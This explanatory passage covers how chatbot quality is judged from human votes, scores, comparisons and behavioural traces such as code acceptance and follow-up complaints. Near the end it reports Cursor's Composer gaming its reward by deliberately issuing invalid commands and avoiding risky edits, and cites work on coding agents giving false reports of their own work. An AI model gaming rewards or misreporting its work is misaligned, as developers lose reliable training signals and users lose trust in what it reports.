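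Voters may judge better when they can test an answer. In *BigCodeArena*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) ran a similar site for programming. Visitors could run both programs before voting, because people often misjudge code they have only read. When the researchers asked AI models to predict the votes, most models did better if they also saw the results of running the programs. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, went from 56.7% correct to 62.3%. This suggests that the votes depended partly on how well the programs worked, not just on how the code looked.

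These voters weren't typical of the public, though. Some were among 15 volunteer experts who followed detailed guidelines. Zhuo and colleagues also kept only 4,731 votes out of more than 14,000 conversations, dropping those in which nobody ran the code or the visitor left after one exchange. People who test a program and ask a follow-up question are probably more careful than average.

Surge AI, which sells expert annotation, has a much lower opinion of Arena's voters. It checked 500 of their votes and disagreed with 52%. In a post, it accuses voters of skimming for two seconds and rewarding confidence over accuracy, and gives two examples. In one, the voter chose an answer that wrongly treated a 9-inch round cake pan as the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. Their areas are about 64 and 117 square inches.

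The 52% disagreement rate is harder to interpret. If Surge counted only votes for A or B, random votes would have produced about 50% disagreement, so the voters did no better than chance. If ties and "both are bad" also counted, the figure reflects less badly on the voters. Suppose Surge and the voters each chose A 35% of the time, B 35%, and the other two options 15% each. Chance agreement would be 2 × 0.35² + 2 × 0.15² = 29%, and their actual agreement of 48% would give a kappa of 0.27, higher than three of the four voter–expert kappas in Arena's own study.

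Surge doesn't explain how it chose the 500 votes, who judged them or whether those judges knew what the visitor had picked. If many of the votes were close calls, experts would often disagree with each other too. Surge and Arena also both have a commercial interest in the answer. The Next Web (2026) reported that Angelopoulos sees Arena as competing "for the same dollar" as Surge and other labelling companies.

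The two sides agree that voters miss factual errors. Chiang and colleagues blamed such mistakes for most of the gap between voters and experts, and in July 2026 Arena launched a leaderboard that combines preference with factual accuracy. Neither study establishes how often voters miss errors when comparing two good models. A developer can find out for their own product by drawing votes at random, hiding the models' names and the voter's choice, and having two experts judge each pair separately. If the experts agree with voters about as often as with each other, replacing the voters with experts would probably change little.

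### Why first place can hang on two votes

Even when voters are careful, very few votes can decide which model ranks first. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, examined 57,477 Arena votes in which one version of GPT-4 narrowly led another. Deleting two votes, or 0.003% of the total, reversed their order. In both votes, one of the two versions had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other.

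Upsets like these have a large effect under the Bradley–Terry model because each vote moves a score in proportion to how surprising it is. If the formula gives a model a 90% chance of winning, a win raises its score by 0.1 units and a loss lowers it by 0.9. Deleting one loss therefore helps the model about as much as adding nine wins. Some upsets are honest judgements, since a weak model can sometimes write the better recipe, but others are mistakes. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, suggests in The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* that the voters may have clicked the wrong button or not paid attention.

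Huang, Shen and colleagues couldn't test the removal of every pair of votes, because 57,477 votes form about 1.65 billion pairs. Instead, they estimated how much each vote influenced the gap between two models, deleted the most influential ones and recalculated the ranking exactly. The reversals they found are therefore real, but this method can miss others.

Most of the other rankings that Huang, Shen and colleagues tested were also fragile. In a ranking of models that interpret images, 28 of 29,845 votes were enough to change the leader, and in historical basketball results it took 17 of 109,892 games. The exception was MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully written questions with expert judges, where it took 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. They think the experts and the questions probably explain this, but they also found that fragility depends on the gap between scores, so a leader that is far ahead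 is safe whoever votes.

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, used their own search method to choose which votes to change in the same Arena data. Deleting five votes or reversing three was enough to change the leader, but altering up to 30 at random barely affected the overall order. They also tried a stricter test, in which the lower-ranked model had to end up so far ahead that the two models' confidence intervals no longer overlapped. That took 13 times as many changes on average across their datasets.

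So a few careless clicks are unlikely to scramble a whole leaderboard, but they can easily decide which of two nearly equal models comes first. A buyer who pays more for the first of two such models may be paying for luck. (A manipulator is more dangerous than a careless voter, because they can aim for the votes that matter most.)

### When one score isn't enough

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that a single score per model can predict every matchup. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time. Both win rates equal odds of 1.5 to 1, so under this assumption A beats C at odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. This is useful because 427 models make 90,951 possible pairs.

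The assumption is weakest for models that resemble each other. If two carbonara recipes are identical except that one leaves out the eggs, nearly everyone who notices will choose the other. If the eggless recipe is compared with a vegan curry, some people will choose on taste, and the missing eggs will matter less. A small difference can therefore decide the comparison between two nearly identical models while barely affecting how either does against other models.

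Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found this pattern in 1.8 million Arena votes from 2023 and 2024. They let the gap between two scores count for more when the models were related, by multiplying it by a number *k*:

log-odds that A beats B = k × (a − b)

For unrelated models, *k* is 1. The estimates for related models were all higher:

| Relationship | k | 95% interval | A predicted 60% win rate becomes |
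|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 | 63.5% |
| Sizes of one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 | 62.5% |
| Other models from one company | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 | 61.2% |

For example, the larger Llama 3 model beat the smaller one in 64.7% of their 7,797 battles that did not end in a tie, compared with the 60.3% predicted from their results against shared opponents. Voters also called ties more often between versions of the same model (44% of votes) than between unrelated models (35%). When comparing versions of the same model, people therefore either saw no difference or agreed more than usual about which was better.

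The size of the effect depends on how ties are counted. The main estimates exclude ties, and the figure for versions drops from 1.37 to 1.19 if each tie counts as half a win, as on Arena. A smaller set of votes from 2025 showed an effect in the same direction but gave less certain estimates. Bakshi and colleagues can't tell whether each voter focuses on the few details that differ or voters vary in how much they like the style that related models share.

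A correction hardly changes the leaderboard, with a largest shift of eight points, because about 89% of the votes are between unrelated models. But the error affects the comparison a developer most needs, between a new version and the one it would replace. In simulations, about 260 direct votes between two versions estimated the win rate with a typical error of three percentage points. When the votes were against other models, an error of 2.5 points remained no matter how many votes the researchers added. A developer should therefore test the new version directly against the old one and use the leaderboard to compare both with competitors.

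### Checking the votes

Good design can prevent some bad votes. Zhuo and colleagues worried that visitors would favour whichever model finished first, so they waited until both results were ready before showing either. Other problems can be detected only after people have voted.

Huang, Wang and colleagues collected the *RSI Arena* votes over four days at a conference and online. They counted a vote only if the person had had time to read both answers, and they discarded every vote from a browser if most of its votes failed this test. They also excluded the organisers' votes and removed noisy data. Of 1,685 votes, 1,291 (77%) passed these checks. The main ranking then left out battles in which the models could search the web, because answers with citations look different. That left 795 votes, fewer than half of those cast. Anyone planning a similar study should allow for losses on this scale.

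They also included battles where one answer was off-topic, and voters chose the on-topic answer in 100 of 102. This shows that hardly anyone was clicking at random, but voters could have spotted an off-topic answer without reading carefully. An on-topic answer with one serious mistake halfway down would be a harder test.

Another approach is to look for suspicious voters. Chiang and colleagues compared each visitor's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. If only 5% of earlier voters had preferred one model in a pair, a new vote for it scores about 0.05, and a long run of such low scores is unlikely to be chance. They tested the method on 25 visitors whose prompts were repetitive or meaningless (for example, "hi" typed a hundred times) and 25 ordinary ones. At the stricter of two settings, it flagged 13 of the first group and one ordinary visitor. It missed the other 12 in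 the first group mostly because they behaved normally some of the time.

Every filter can also remove good votes. A minimum reading time discards the vote of someone who sees in the first line that a recipe isn't vegan and rightly stops reading, and a test for unusual votes can penalise someone with unusual but sincere tastes. The safest course is to write the rules before seeing any results and to publish the ranking with and without the excluded votes, so that readers can see whether the filter changed the leader.

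## Choosing between a score and a comparison

Whether to ask people for scores or comparisons depends on what the developer has to decide. A developer choosing between two versions of a chatbot only needs to know which one people prefer. To check that a version meets a minimum standard, the developer needs people to judge each answer on its own, because the better of two answers may still be bad. To judge whether a better version is worth a higher running cost, the developer needs to know how much better it is.

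Comparisons provide ordinal information, which is the order of the outputs without the distances between them. Scores can also provide cardinal information, which includes those distances, but only if people use the scale so that going from 2 to 4 is twice the improvement of going from 2 to 3.

### What comparisons remove and what they lose

Suppose two people agree that carbonara recipe A is better than recipe B, but one scores harshly and the other leniently. The harsh person would give A a 3 and B a 2, and the lenient person would give A a 5 and B a 4. If the harsh person scores only A and the lenient person scores only B, B wins by 4 to 3, although both would have chosen A in a comparison.

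Even experts differ this much. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked 15 specialists in Chinese painting to score paintings from 1 to 5, after showing them reference paintings for each level. The specialists' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their use of the extreme scores 1 and 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. (Some of this may reflect the paintings, since each specialist judged only one of three categories.)

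Comparisons lose the size of each person's preference. Take ten users who see both recipes:

| | Score for A | Score for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six users | 4 | 3 | A |
| Four users | 1 | 4 | B |
| Overall | 2.8 on average | 3.4 on average | A wins 60% |

A wins the vote but B has the higher average, because six users slightly prefer A while the other four strongly dislike it. If the chatbot has to give everyone the same recipe, B is probably the safer choice. This assumes that the three points each of the four users loses with A matter three times as much as the one point each of the others gains.

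An average alone would also hide disagreement among raters, so developers should look at how the scores are spread. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) provides public data on this, with 25 scores for each of 750 AI answers to open-ended prompts. It also includes pairwise choices that people marked as strong or weak preferences.

### How often scores and comparisons disagree

In 2023, Bansal, Dang and Grover, in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested whether the answer with the higher score is also the one people choose. They used 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot. Thirteen crowd workers scored answers one at a time from 1 to 7, and another thirteen compared the two answers in each pair and could call them equal. The researchers combined three workers' verdicts on each item and got these results:

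| Scores against comparisons | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% |
| A tie in one form and a winner in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

The two forms therefore disagreed on about 59% of pairs, but most of those disagreements involved a tie. Ties in the scores were likely because around 80% of answers scored above 4. Even when both forms produced a winner, the winners differed 34% of the time.

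Some of this is disagreement between people, because different workers did the scoring and the comparing. When all the workers made comparisons, Bansal and colleagues found that the majority verdict of three matched a fourth worker's 62.7% of the time, with half credit when only one side called a tie. By the same rule, the scores and comparisons in the table match 40.6% + 45.0% / 2 = 63.1% of the time. So changing the form of the question added little disagreement beyond that between workers. It probably added some, since two groups of three should agree more often than a group and one individual.

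Bansal and colleagues then tried a third method, in which workers saw both answers together and scored each one. The order of these scores disagreed with that of the separate scores 58% of the time. The researchers attribute this to people paying attention to different qualities when they see two answers together. In one case, workers who compared two answers chose the denser one because the other seemed dull, while those who scored them separately marked the dense answer down for not following the instructions. Elsewhere the researchers describe the opposite tendency, in which density raises scores and accuracy decides comparisons, so it's unclear which qualities each method favours. To test their explanation, they would have needed to repeat the separate scoring with new workers and see how often that alone changed the order.

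The form of the final test also affected which model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, both supplied by GPT-3.5, and had each pick the best of 64 answers from Alpaca. People then compared the picks with answers from an OpenAI model. The reward model trained on comparisons won 45.1% of the time, the one trained on scores 39.2%, and a random pick 33.9%. But when people scored the answers instead, the two reward models improved on random picks by 4.3 and 5 points, so the advantage of training on comparisons disappeared. A developer should run the final test in both forms before concluding that one form of feedback trains better models.

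### More agreement, but at what cost?

Zhao and colleagues ran a cleaner test by having the same experts both score and compare the same paintings. Five specialists per category scored 50 paintings on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. After a two-day break, they compared 612 pairs of those paintings on the same qualities. The researchers turned each expert's scores and comparisons into rankings and measured agreement between experts with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. Agreement was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores.

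However, the comparisons took about 108 hours of expert time, and the scores only about 7. To rule out the larger number of comparisons as the explanation, Zhao and colleagues converted the scores into choices on the same 612 pairs. The comparisons were still more reliable, with an average kappa of 0.373 against 0.306. This shows that a single comparison is somewhat more reliable than the choice implied by two scores, but not that comparing is a better use of an expert's time.

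The same data suggest that scoring may be the better use of experts' time. Three experts' scores took about 1.4 hours and produced rankings that had a correlation of 0.910 with the full panel's ranking from scores. One expert's comparisons took about 7.2 hours and had a correlation of 0.860 with the full panel's ranking from comparisons. The experts made their comparisons second, when they already knew the paintings, which could have helped them agree. These figures measure how stable each ranking was, not how accurate, and they use different reference rankings. Even so, a developer with a fixed budget should consider paying more people to give scores before paying a few people to make hundreds of comparisons.

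Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, found a similar advantage in a much smaller study. Eight people did three tasks of ten questions each:

| Task | Average kappa between people | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| Score how well a caption fits its image | 0.69 | 10.16 |
| Choose which of two images has the better-fitting caption | 0.85 | 9.45 |
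| Choose the better of two captions for one image | 0.78 | 9.52 |

The first kappa comes from converting each person's scores into choices and leaving out ties.

Many of the comparisons were easy. In the second task, the two captions differed by an average of 2.57 points on a five-point scale, based on scores from an earlier dataset. In the third task, the gap was 1.16 points, and agreement was lower. Two versions of a chatbot may be much closer in quality. The time saved was also small, and ten scores contain more information than ten choices because they imply an order for up to 45 pairs.

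Minni and colleagues also trained models to predict caption quality from either 9,988 scores or the same number of comparisons, and both kinds of model ranked new captions almost equally well. This shows that a model can learn to rank captions without data on how much better one is than another. But they had calculated the comparisons from average scores, so it remains unclear whether comparisons made by people would work as well.

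### Asking how much better

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that a ranking of answers isn't enough for training. Their proof uses two models that differ on only two questions. Model 1 gives the better answer to the first question and model 2 to the second. One developer cares more about the first question and another cares more about the second, but they agree on which answer to each question is better, so their pairwise choices are identical. Any training method that uses only those choices must pick the same model for both developers, and one of them will get the wrong model.

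The Bradley–Terry model estimates the distance between two answers from how consistently people choose one over the other. Whitfill and Slocum argue that this consistency doesn't measure how much the difference matters. Nearly everyone will prefer a recipe that spells "pecorino" correctly to one that doesn't, and a safe recipe to one that makes them ill. The votes look the same in both cases, though avoiding illness is far more important than correct spelling. A developer can supply some of the missing information directly, for instance by giving safety questions more weight in training, but only for differences they've thought of in advance.

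Whitfill and Slocum instead asked people how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. They collected more than 25,000 of these judgements from five labellers, who reported that naming an amount added roughly 6–10% to the time per pair. To put the labellers on a common scale, the researchers divided each person's amounts by their standard deviation. Nobody paid, so the accuracy of the amounts depends on how well the labellers predicted what they would pay.

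In a simple test, labellers judged three pairs of answers separately and then said which of the two complete sets they preferred. A method that used the amounts picked the preferred set in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for one that used only the choices. The researchers then trained a chatbot in both ways:

| Test | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the answer people preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
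| The same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Using the amounts helped where people said the difference was large and hurt on matters of style. The argument predicts this trade-off, and many developers would accept it. But both chatbots favoured the preferred answer only slightly more often than chance, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much a well-trained product would gain.

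A more familiar way to record strength of preference is a graded choice, in which raters mark one answer as slightly better, better or much better. Developers can use these grades in training by choosing numbers to represent them. They can require the winner's score to lead by a margin set for each grade, such as 3 for "much better" and 1 for "slightly better". They can also count a strong preference up to three times, or treat "slightly better" as a 75% chance that the answer really is better.

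Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, learn them from the data instead. Their reward model gives each answer a score as usual, and training also finds the cut-offs between grades. The chance that a verdict falls below a cut-off *c* is

P(verdict below c) = 1 / (1 + e^−(c − gap))

where *gap* is the first answer's score minus the second's. Suppose training puts the cut-offs for "slightly better", "better" and "much better" at 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and the gap is 2. Then 27% of raters should say "much better", 35% "better" and 20% "slightly better", while the remaining 18% should call a tie or prefer the other answer.

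On a standard test of reward models, this method made 282 errors, compared with 433 for a Bradley–Terry model that ignored the grades. Its lead over the older ways of using grades was less consistent. The best version had the highest average in 7 of 12 combinations of training data, model and test.

Asking raters to grade or quantify their preference brings back part of the problem that comparisons solve, because one person's "slightly better" is another's "much better". This doesn't affect the order in which a rater puts the two answers, so a developer who comes to distrust the grades can still use the choices.

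### Scoring answers side by side

Another compromise is to show several answers together and ask for a score for each. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with professional translators, who marked errors in Japanese translations of English texts and scored each translation from 0 to 100. The scale had written descriptions; for example, 85–100 meant that a translation needed little or no proofreading, and 45–60 meant that it was usable only after substantial revision.

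When translators scored three translations at once instead of one, their average time fell from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds per passage, since they had to read the original only once. The average difference between two translators' scores for the same passage also fell, from 20 points to 17. Showing four at once gave no further improvement.

The main worry about scoring answers together is that a strong answer makes the others look worse. Zouhar and colleagues found that this effect lowered scores by about half a point on average, which is small compared with most of the differences between systems. But the average score across the ten sets of translations rose from 72.9 when translators saw them one at a time to 76.9 when they saw three at once, and the professional human translation moved from fifth place to third. A developer who sets a pass mark of 75 for answers that raters see one at a time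 therefore can't apply it to answers they see together.

### Fitting scores and comparisons together

A developer who already has both kinds of data doesn't have to discard either. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, treat a rating as a comparison with an imaginary answer that is just good enough. In the simplest case, with thumbs and plain choices, the choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and a thumbs up counts as a win over the imaginary answer:

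P(thumbs up for A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − t))

Here *a* is answer A's score and *t* is the score of the imaginary answer. The software looks for the values that best fit all the thumbs and choices at once. If A's score is 2 and B's is 1, A should win 73% of comparisons with B, whatever *t* is. If *t* is 0, A should get a thumbs up 88% of the time and B 73%. If *t* is 3, those figures fall to 27% and 12%. The comparisons help to rank the answers, and the thumbs show whether either is good enough.

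The model assumes that the same underlying quality determines both ratings and pairwise choices. If people reward accuracy in one and density in the other, as Bansal and colleagues suspected, a single score can't describe both. A developer can check this by fitting scores to each kind of data separately and comparing the resulting rankings.

Combining ratings and comparisons doesn't always save effort. In simulations with 100 items, Fageot and colleagues found that comparisons alone did slightly better than a mixture when both forms took equal effort and every item was equally important. The mixture did better when ratings took less effort, getting the best items right was most important, and the ratings came first so that the comparisons could concentrate on the top-rated items. In the most favourable case, the correlation with the true scores, weighted towards the best items, rose from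 about 0.6 with either form alone to over 0.9. It stayed there as long as each form received at least a tenth of the budget. That budget was large enough for 1,000 ratings per item, though, and the gains were smaller with less data.

Scoring first can save many judgements when there are a lot of candidates. If a developer wants to find the best of 20 chatbot versions, comparing every pair 50 times would take 190 × 50 = 9,500 judgements. Scoring each version 50 times and then comparing each pair of the top four 50 times would take 20 × 50 + 6 × 50 = 1,300. Noisy scores could eliminate the best version in the first round, so the developer should keep any version whose margin of error reaches the top group. A study that used only comparisons could also drop weak versions along the way, which would narrow the difference.

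Zhao and colleagues ranked the paintings mainly from the comparisons, then fixed the scale with a few paintings whose scores the experts had largely agreed on. They could then report results from 1 to 5 without relying on every expert's use of the scale. Two ways of fitting the comparisons gave nearly identical results with these fixed points but diverged without them.

Most of the work in judging chatbot answers is reading them. A paid rater who has carefully read two recipes needs only a few more seconds to say which is better and whether each is acceptable, so it usually makes sense to ask for both judgments.

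### Matching the form to the purpose

| Purpose | Recommended form | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rank two or more similar versions | Pairwise choices, with options for a tie and for "both are bad" | The winner may be much worse for a minority of users |
| Check a minimum standard | Scores or pass/fail verdicts on single answers, with written descriptions of each level | Raters apply different standards, which also drift over time |
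| Measure how much better a version is | Scores for answers shown side by side, with every rater scoring both versions | Scores aren't comparable with those for answers shown singly, and equal steps on the scale may not be equally important |
| Train a model to fix serious faults first | Pairwise choices with grades or stated amounts | People express strength differently, and style may get worse |
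| Find the best of many versions | Scores for all, then comparisons among the leaders | The first round may eliminate the best version |

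## Reading what users do: follow-up messages, edits, regenerations and departures

Few users of a live product are willing to rate answers or choose between them, but everyone who reads a chatbot's answer then copies it, argues with it, asks for another, closes the window or does something else. These behavioural signals require no extra effort from users and cover nearly every conversation, which avoids much of the non-response bias in volunteered ratings. However, users act for their own reasons, and the developer has to guess what they were.

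### What each trace could mean

Every common trace has an obvious reading and at least one innocent explanation that defeats it:

| What the user does | Usual inference | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the answer | It was useful | They are sending it to a friend to ask if it's right |
| Edits the answer | The changed parts were wrong | Their plans changed, and six guests are coming instead of two |
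| Accepts a code suggestion | The code was right | It was close enough to be worth correcting |
| Regenerates the answer | The first one was bad | They liked it and want more ideas |
| Rephrases the question | The answer missed the point | They noticed that their own question was unclear |
| Changes the subject | They gave up | The first question was settled |
| Says thanks | The answer worked | They are polite and haven't tried it yet |
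| Keeps talking | They are enjoying it | The problem still isn't solved |
| Leaves | They gave up | They got what they came for |

Departures are the hardest of these signals to interpret. *TRACE* (2026), which describes a system for finding failures in the logs of AI agents, lists session abandonment among its explicit signs of dissatisfaction, alongside a thumbs down. Abandonment is only useful as a sign if the developer can distinguish it from finishing a task. Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot for a carbonara recipe. Ninety get a good one, and 72 of them leave at once to start cooking. Ten get a bad one, and five of them leave while the other five complain. Then 72 of the 77 people who left were satisfied, and a better chatbot would increase departures.

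Some behavioural traces are at least weakly linked to satisfaction. In the Google coding assistant that Nam and colleagues studied, conversations lasted about 10 turns when developers sounded frustrated, 6 when they sounded pleased and 4 when they sounded neutral. Developers who sounded more negative in the first four weeks were also less likely to use the assistant in the next four, but the correlation was only 0.15, so tone accounted for about 2% of the variation in who came back. Nam and colleagues suggest that regeneration may also be a sign of trouble but haven't tested this.

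### The lesson from web search

Search engines faced this problem long before chatbots did. A click on the third search result doesn't show that the page is good. The user chose it from a title and a line of text, and people click on high-ranked results partly because they are at the top. But if the user looked at the first two results and skipped them, the click does suggest that the third looked better. According to *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), systems that learn from clicks treat them as relative preferences instead of absolute judgements because of this bias towards high-ranked results.

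A chatbot usually shows one answer, so there is nothing for the user to skip. Chang and colleagues add that people rarely click the links in an answer, and that it's unclear what those clicks mean. Regenerations and edits do provide a comparison. If someone regenerates a recipe and copies the second version, they probably preferred it to the first. If someone edits a recipe before saving it, they preferred their version to the chatbot's. A developer can feed such pairs into the Bradley–Terry model like any other pairwise choice. However, people stop regenerating when they are satisfied, so the last answer has an advantage regardless of which model wrote it.

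An A/B test can supply a comparison when a behavioural signal doesn't contain one. A copying rate of 12% means little by itself, because nobody knows how many satisfied users copy. If a second version gets 14% in the test, and the gap is too large to be chance, the versions differ in some way that affects copying, though not necessarily in quality. For example, users may copy a short recipe but read a long one on the screen.

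### Accepted and rejected code

Coding assistants produce the cleanest behavioural data. They suggest code as a programmer types, and the programmer either presses Tab to accept it or keeps typing. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) analysed 66,329 such interactions from one company, and cites an earlier study in which developers rejected about 70% of GitHub Copilot's suggestions.

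Whether a suggestion counts as rejected depends partly on how rejection is defined. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a plugin that records a rejection if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. A user who spends more than ten seconds reading a long suggestion is therefore recorded as rejecting it.

Acceptance also depends on when a suggestion appears. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) describes a filter that withheld suggestions when the developer seemed unlikely to want one, based on typing speed, file navigation and editing activity but not the code itself. Over four months the acceptance rate rose from 18.4% to 34.2%, although the underlying model was no better at programming.

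But the filter probably can't explain the whole rise. It stopped 35% of calls to the model. Even if users would have rejected every suggestion from those calls, removing them would raise acceptance only to 18.4 / 0.65 = 28.3%. Something else must have changed too, such as the mix of users or how much they trusted the suggestions they saw.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its model directly on these decisions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained the method in September 2025. Suppose the company wants the model to show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. It can give the model 0.75 points for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

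0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only when *p* is above 25%. The model therefore learns when to stay silent as well as what to suggest. (The reward Cursor actually uses also takes account of the suggestion's size and of jumps to other parts of the code.) The method needs fresh decisions about the current model's suggestions, so Cursor releases a new version to users and collects the data for the next step within about two hours.

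The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). If they had been accepting 25 out of 100, they now accepted 25 out of 79. They benefited from 21 fewer interruptions, but most people wouldn't take "28% higher" to mean that.

GitHub publishes enough about its "next edit" suggestions, which propose changes to existing code, for the same calculation. These are changes against the previous version in A/B tests, and the last column treats them as relative changes:

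| 2025 release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Suggestions hidden by users | Accepted suggestions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | 0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | −4% |

The November release had the largest rise in acceptance rate, yet users accepted slightly fewer suggestions in total. That may be what some users wanted, since some developers had told GitHub that the model interrupted too much. Others wanted suggestions sooner and more often, so a single acceptance rate averages over people with opposite preferences.

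A developer can also raise the acceptance rate by making suggestions trivial, such as a closing bracket. GitHub's *The road to better completions* says that the company originally tuned Copilot for the highest acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts how many accepted characters are still in the code later. This measure detects when a programmer accepts a suggestion but deletes it after reading it properly, though it misses padding that nobody removes. An early version of GitHub's new model wrote long completions with too many comments until the company penalised them.

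Cursor has since extended its method to Composer, an agent that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards and can release an improved model every five hours. In an A/B test, edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The new version was also 10.3% faster, which could explain some of the drop in complaints.

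Composer also learned to exploit gaps in how Cursor read the traces. Cursor originally discarded cases with invalid commands, so Composer learned to issue one deliberately when it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the second problem because it was tracking how often Composer made edits. If a developer leaves certain cases out of the data, such as failed commands or unclear cases, a model can learn to produce those cases to avoid being penalized for failures.

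### Finding complaints in follow-up messages

Conversation offers fewer clear yes-or-no decisions, but people often say what went wrong. To use this, developers have an AI model read each conversation in three steps. It first picks out the messages that contain feedback and ignores those that just ask something new. It then sorts the feedback by type. Liu and colleagues and Don-Yehiya and colleagues use the same five types:

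| Type | Example after a carbonara recipe | What it tells the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "I asked for something quick" | The answer missed part of the request |
| Points out an error and corrects it | "It's egg yolks, not cream" | What to change |
| Points out an error without correcting it | "This doesn't work" | Something is wrong |
| Asks for clarification | "Are you sure about raw eggs?" | Something is missing or doubtful |
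| Praises | "Great, that worked" | The answer met the need |

Borderline cases need careful rules. For example, the instructions in *Conv-to-Bench* (2026), which turns conversations about code into test questions, count thanks as positive feedback only if they clearly refer to how useful the answer was.

The first step, detecting which messages contain feedback, is less reliable than it looks. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label every message in full conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged were correctly identified. It had done much better on short excerpts chosen because they contained feedback, so developers should test a detector on whole conversations. GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and current ones may do better.

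However, a better detector can't find dissatisfaction that the user didn't express. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) used an unusual set of 107 ChatGPT conversations in which the users themselves had marked the answers that disappointed them. Of the 824 messages, 17.8% came straight after such an answer. The researchers had various models rank the messages by how dissatisfied the writer seemed, then averaged the share of correct flags over stricter and looser cut-offs. Random ranking would score 17.8%, and the best model scored 33.2%. A similar model that saw only the chatbot's answer, not the user's reply, scored 32.0%. With so few conversations, that difference is too small to be meaningful, so the reply added almost no information for the best kind of model, although it did help GPT-5.1.

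As with clicks, comparison helped, and one method improved from 20.0% to 32.8% when it could compare each message with the same user's previous one. For example, one user typed a full request for an Instagram profile, then replied to the result with the single word "SHORTER". The sudden change of manner suggests a complaint, though a one-word message isn't a complaint in itself.

Detectors also raise false alarms. One GPT-based detector in this study labelled a message as dissatisfied when the user had only pasted in the next line of code. Nam and colleagues found that their software classified pasted error messages as anger, because logs are full of words like "failed" and "fatal". They fixed this by adding a second step to separate the developer's own words from the computer's output. Their method then matched human labels 75% of the time and found a positive or negative tone in about 8%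 of turns, more than 13 times as many as had a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating.

The tone of a follow-up message is a poor substitute for its content. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) looked at conversations in which users challenged an agent's false account of its own work. Only 40% of 849 messages sounded dissatisfied, compared with 18% in ordinary conversations, and just over half were neutral. Some of the complaints contained test results, which give a developer far more information than an angry "this is useless". One user whose agent had reported a fix replied that the program was "still failing in CI", the project's automatic tests.

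The third step separates complaints that would apply to anyone who asked the same question from those that reflect personal taste. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had an AI model keep complaints about factual errors, faulty logic, safety and missing essentials. The model dropped about half of the complaints, such as "make it shorter" or "it should be vegan". A human annotator checked 165 of these decisions and judged 86% right and 7% wrong, but didn't know the subject well enough to judge the rest.

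This filter makes sense for a single complaint, but it can discard evidence of a wider problem. One user who asks for a shorter recipe is expressing a personal preference. If 40% of users ask for one, the recipes are too long for most purposes, but no individual message will show that. Developers should therefore count the filtered complaints before discarding them.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a way to learn from follow-up messages without sorting them first. Roughly, the model rescores its own answer given the user's reply, and training discourages the words that now score lower. If someone asks for an email and then asks "What is 27*4?", the second message barely changes the email's scores, so the model learns almost nothing from it. This handles irrelevant messages, but the model could still learn one person's taste from a relevant one, such as a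 request for a vegan version.

### Do these complaints improve a model?

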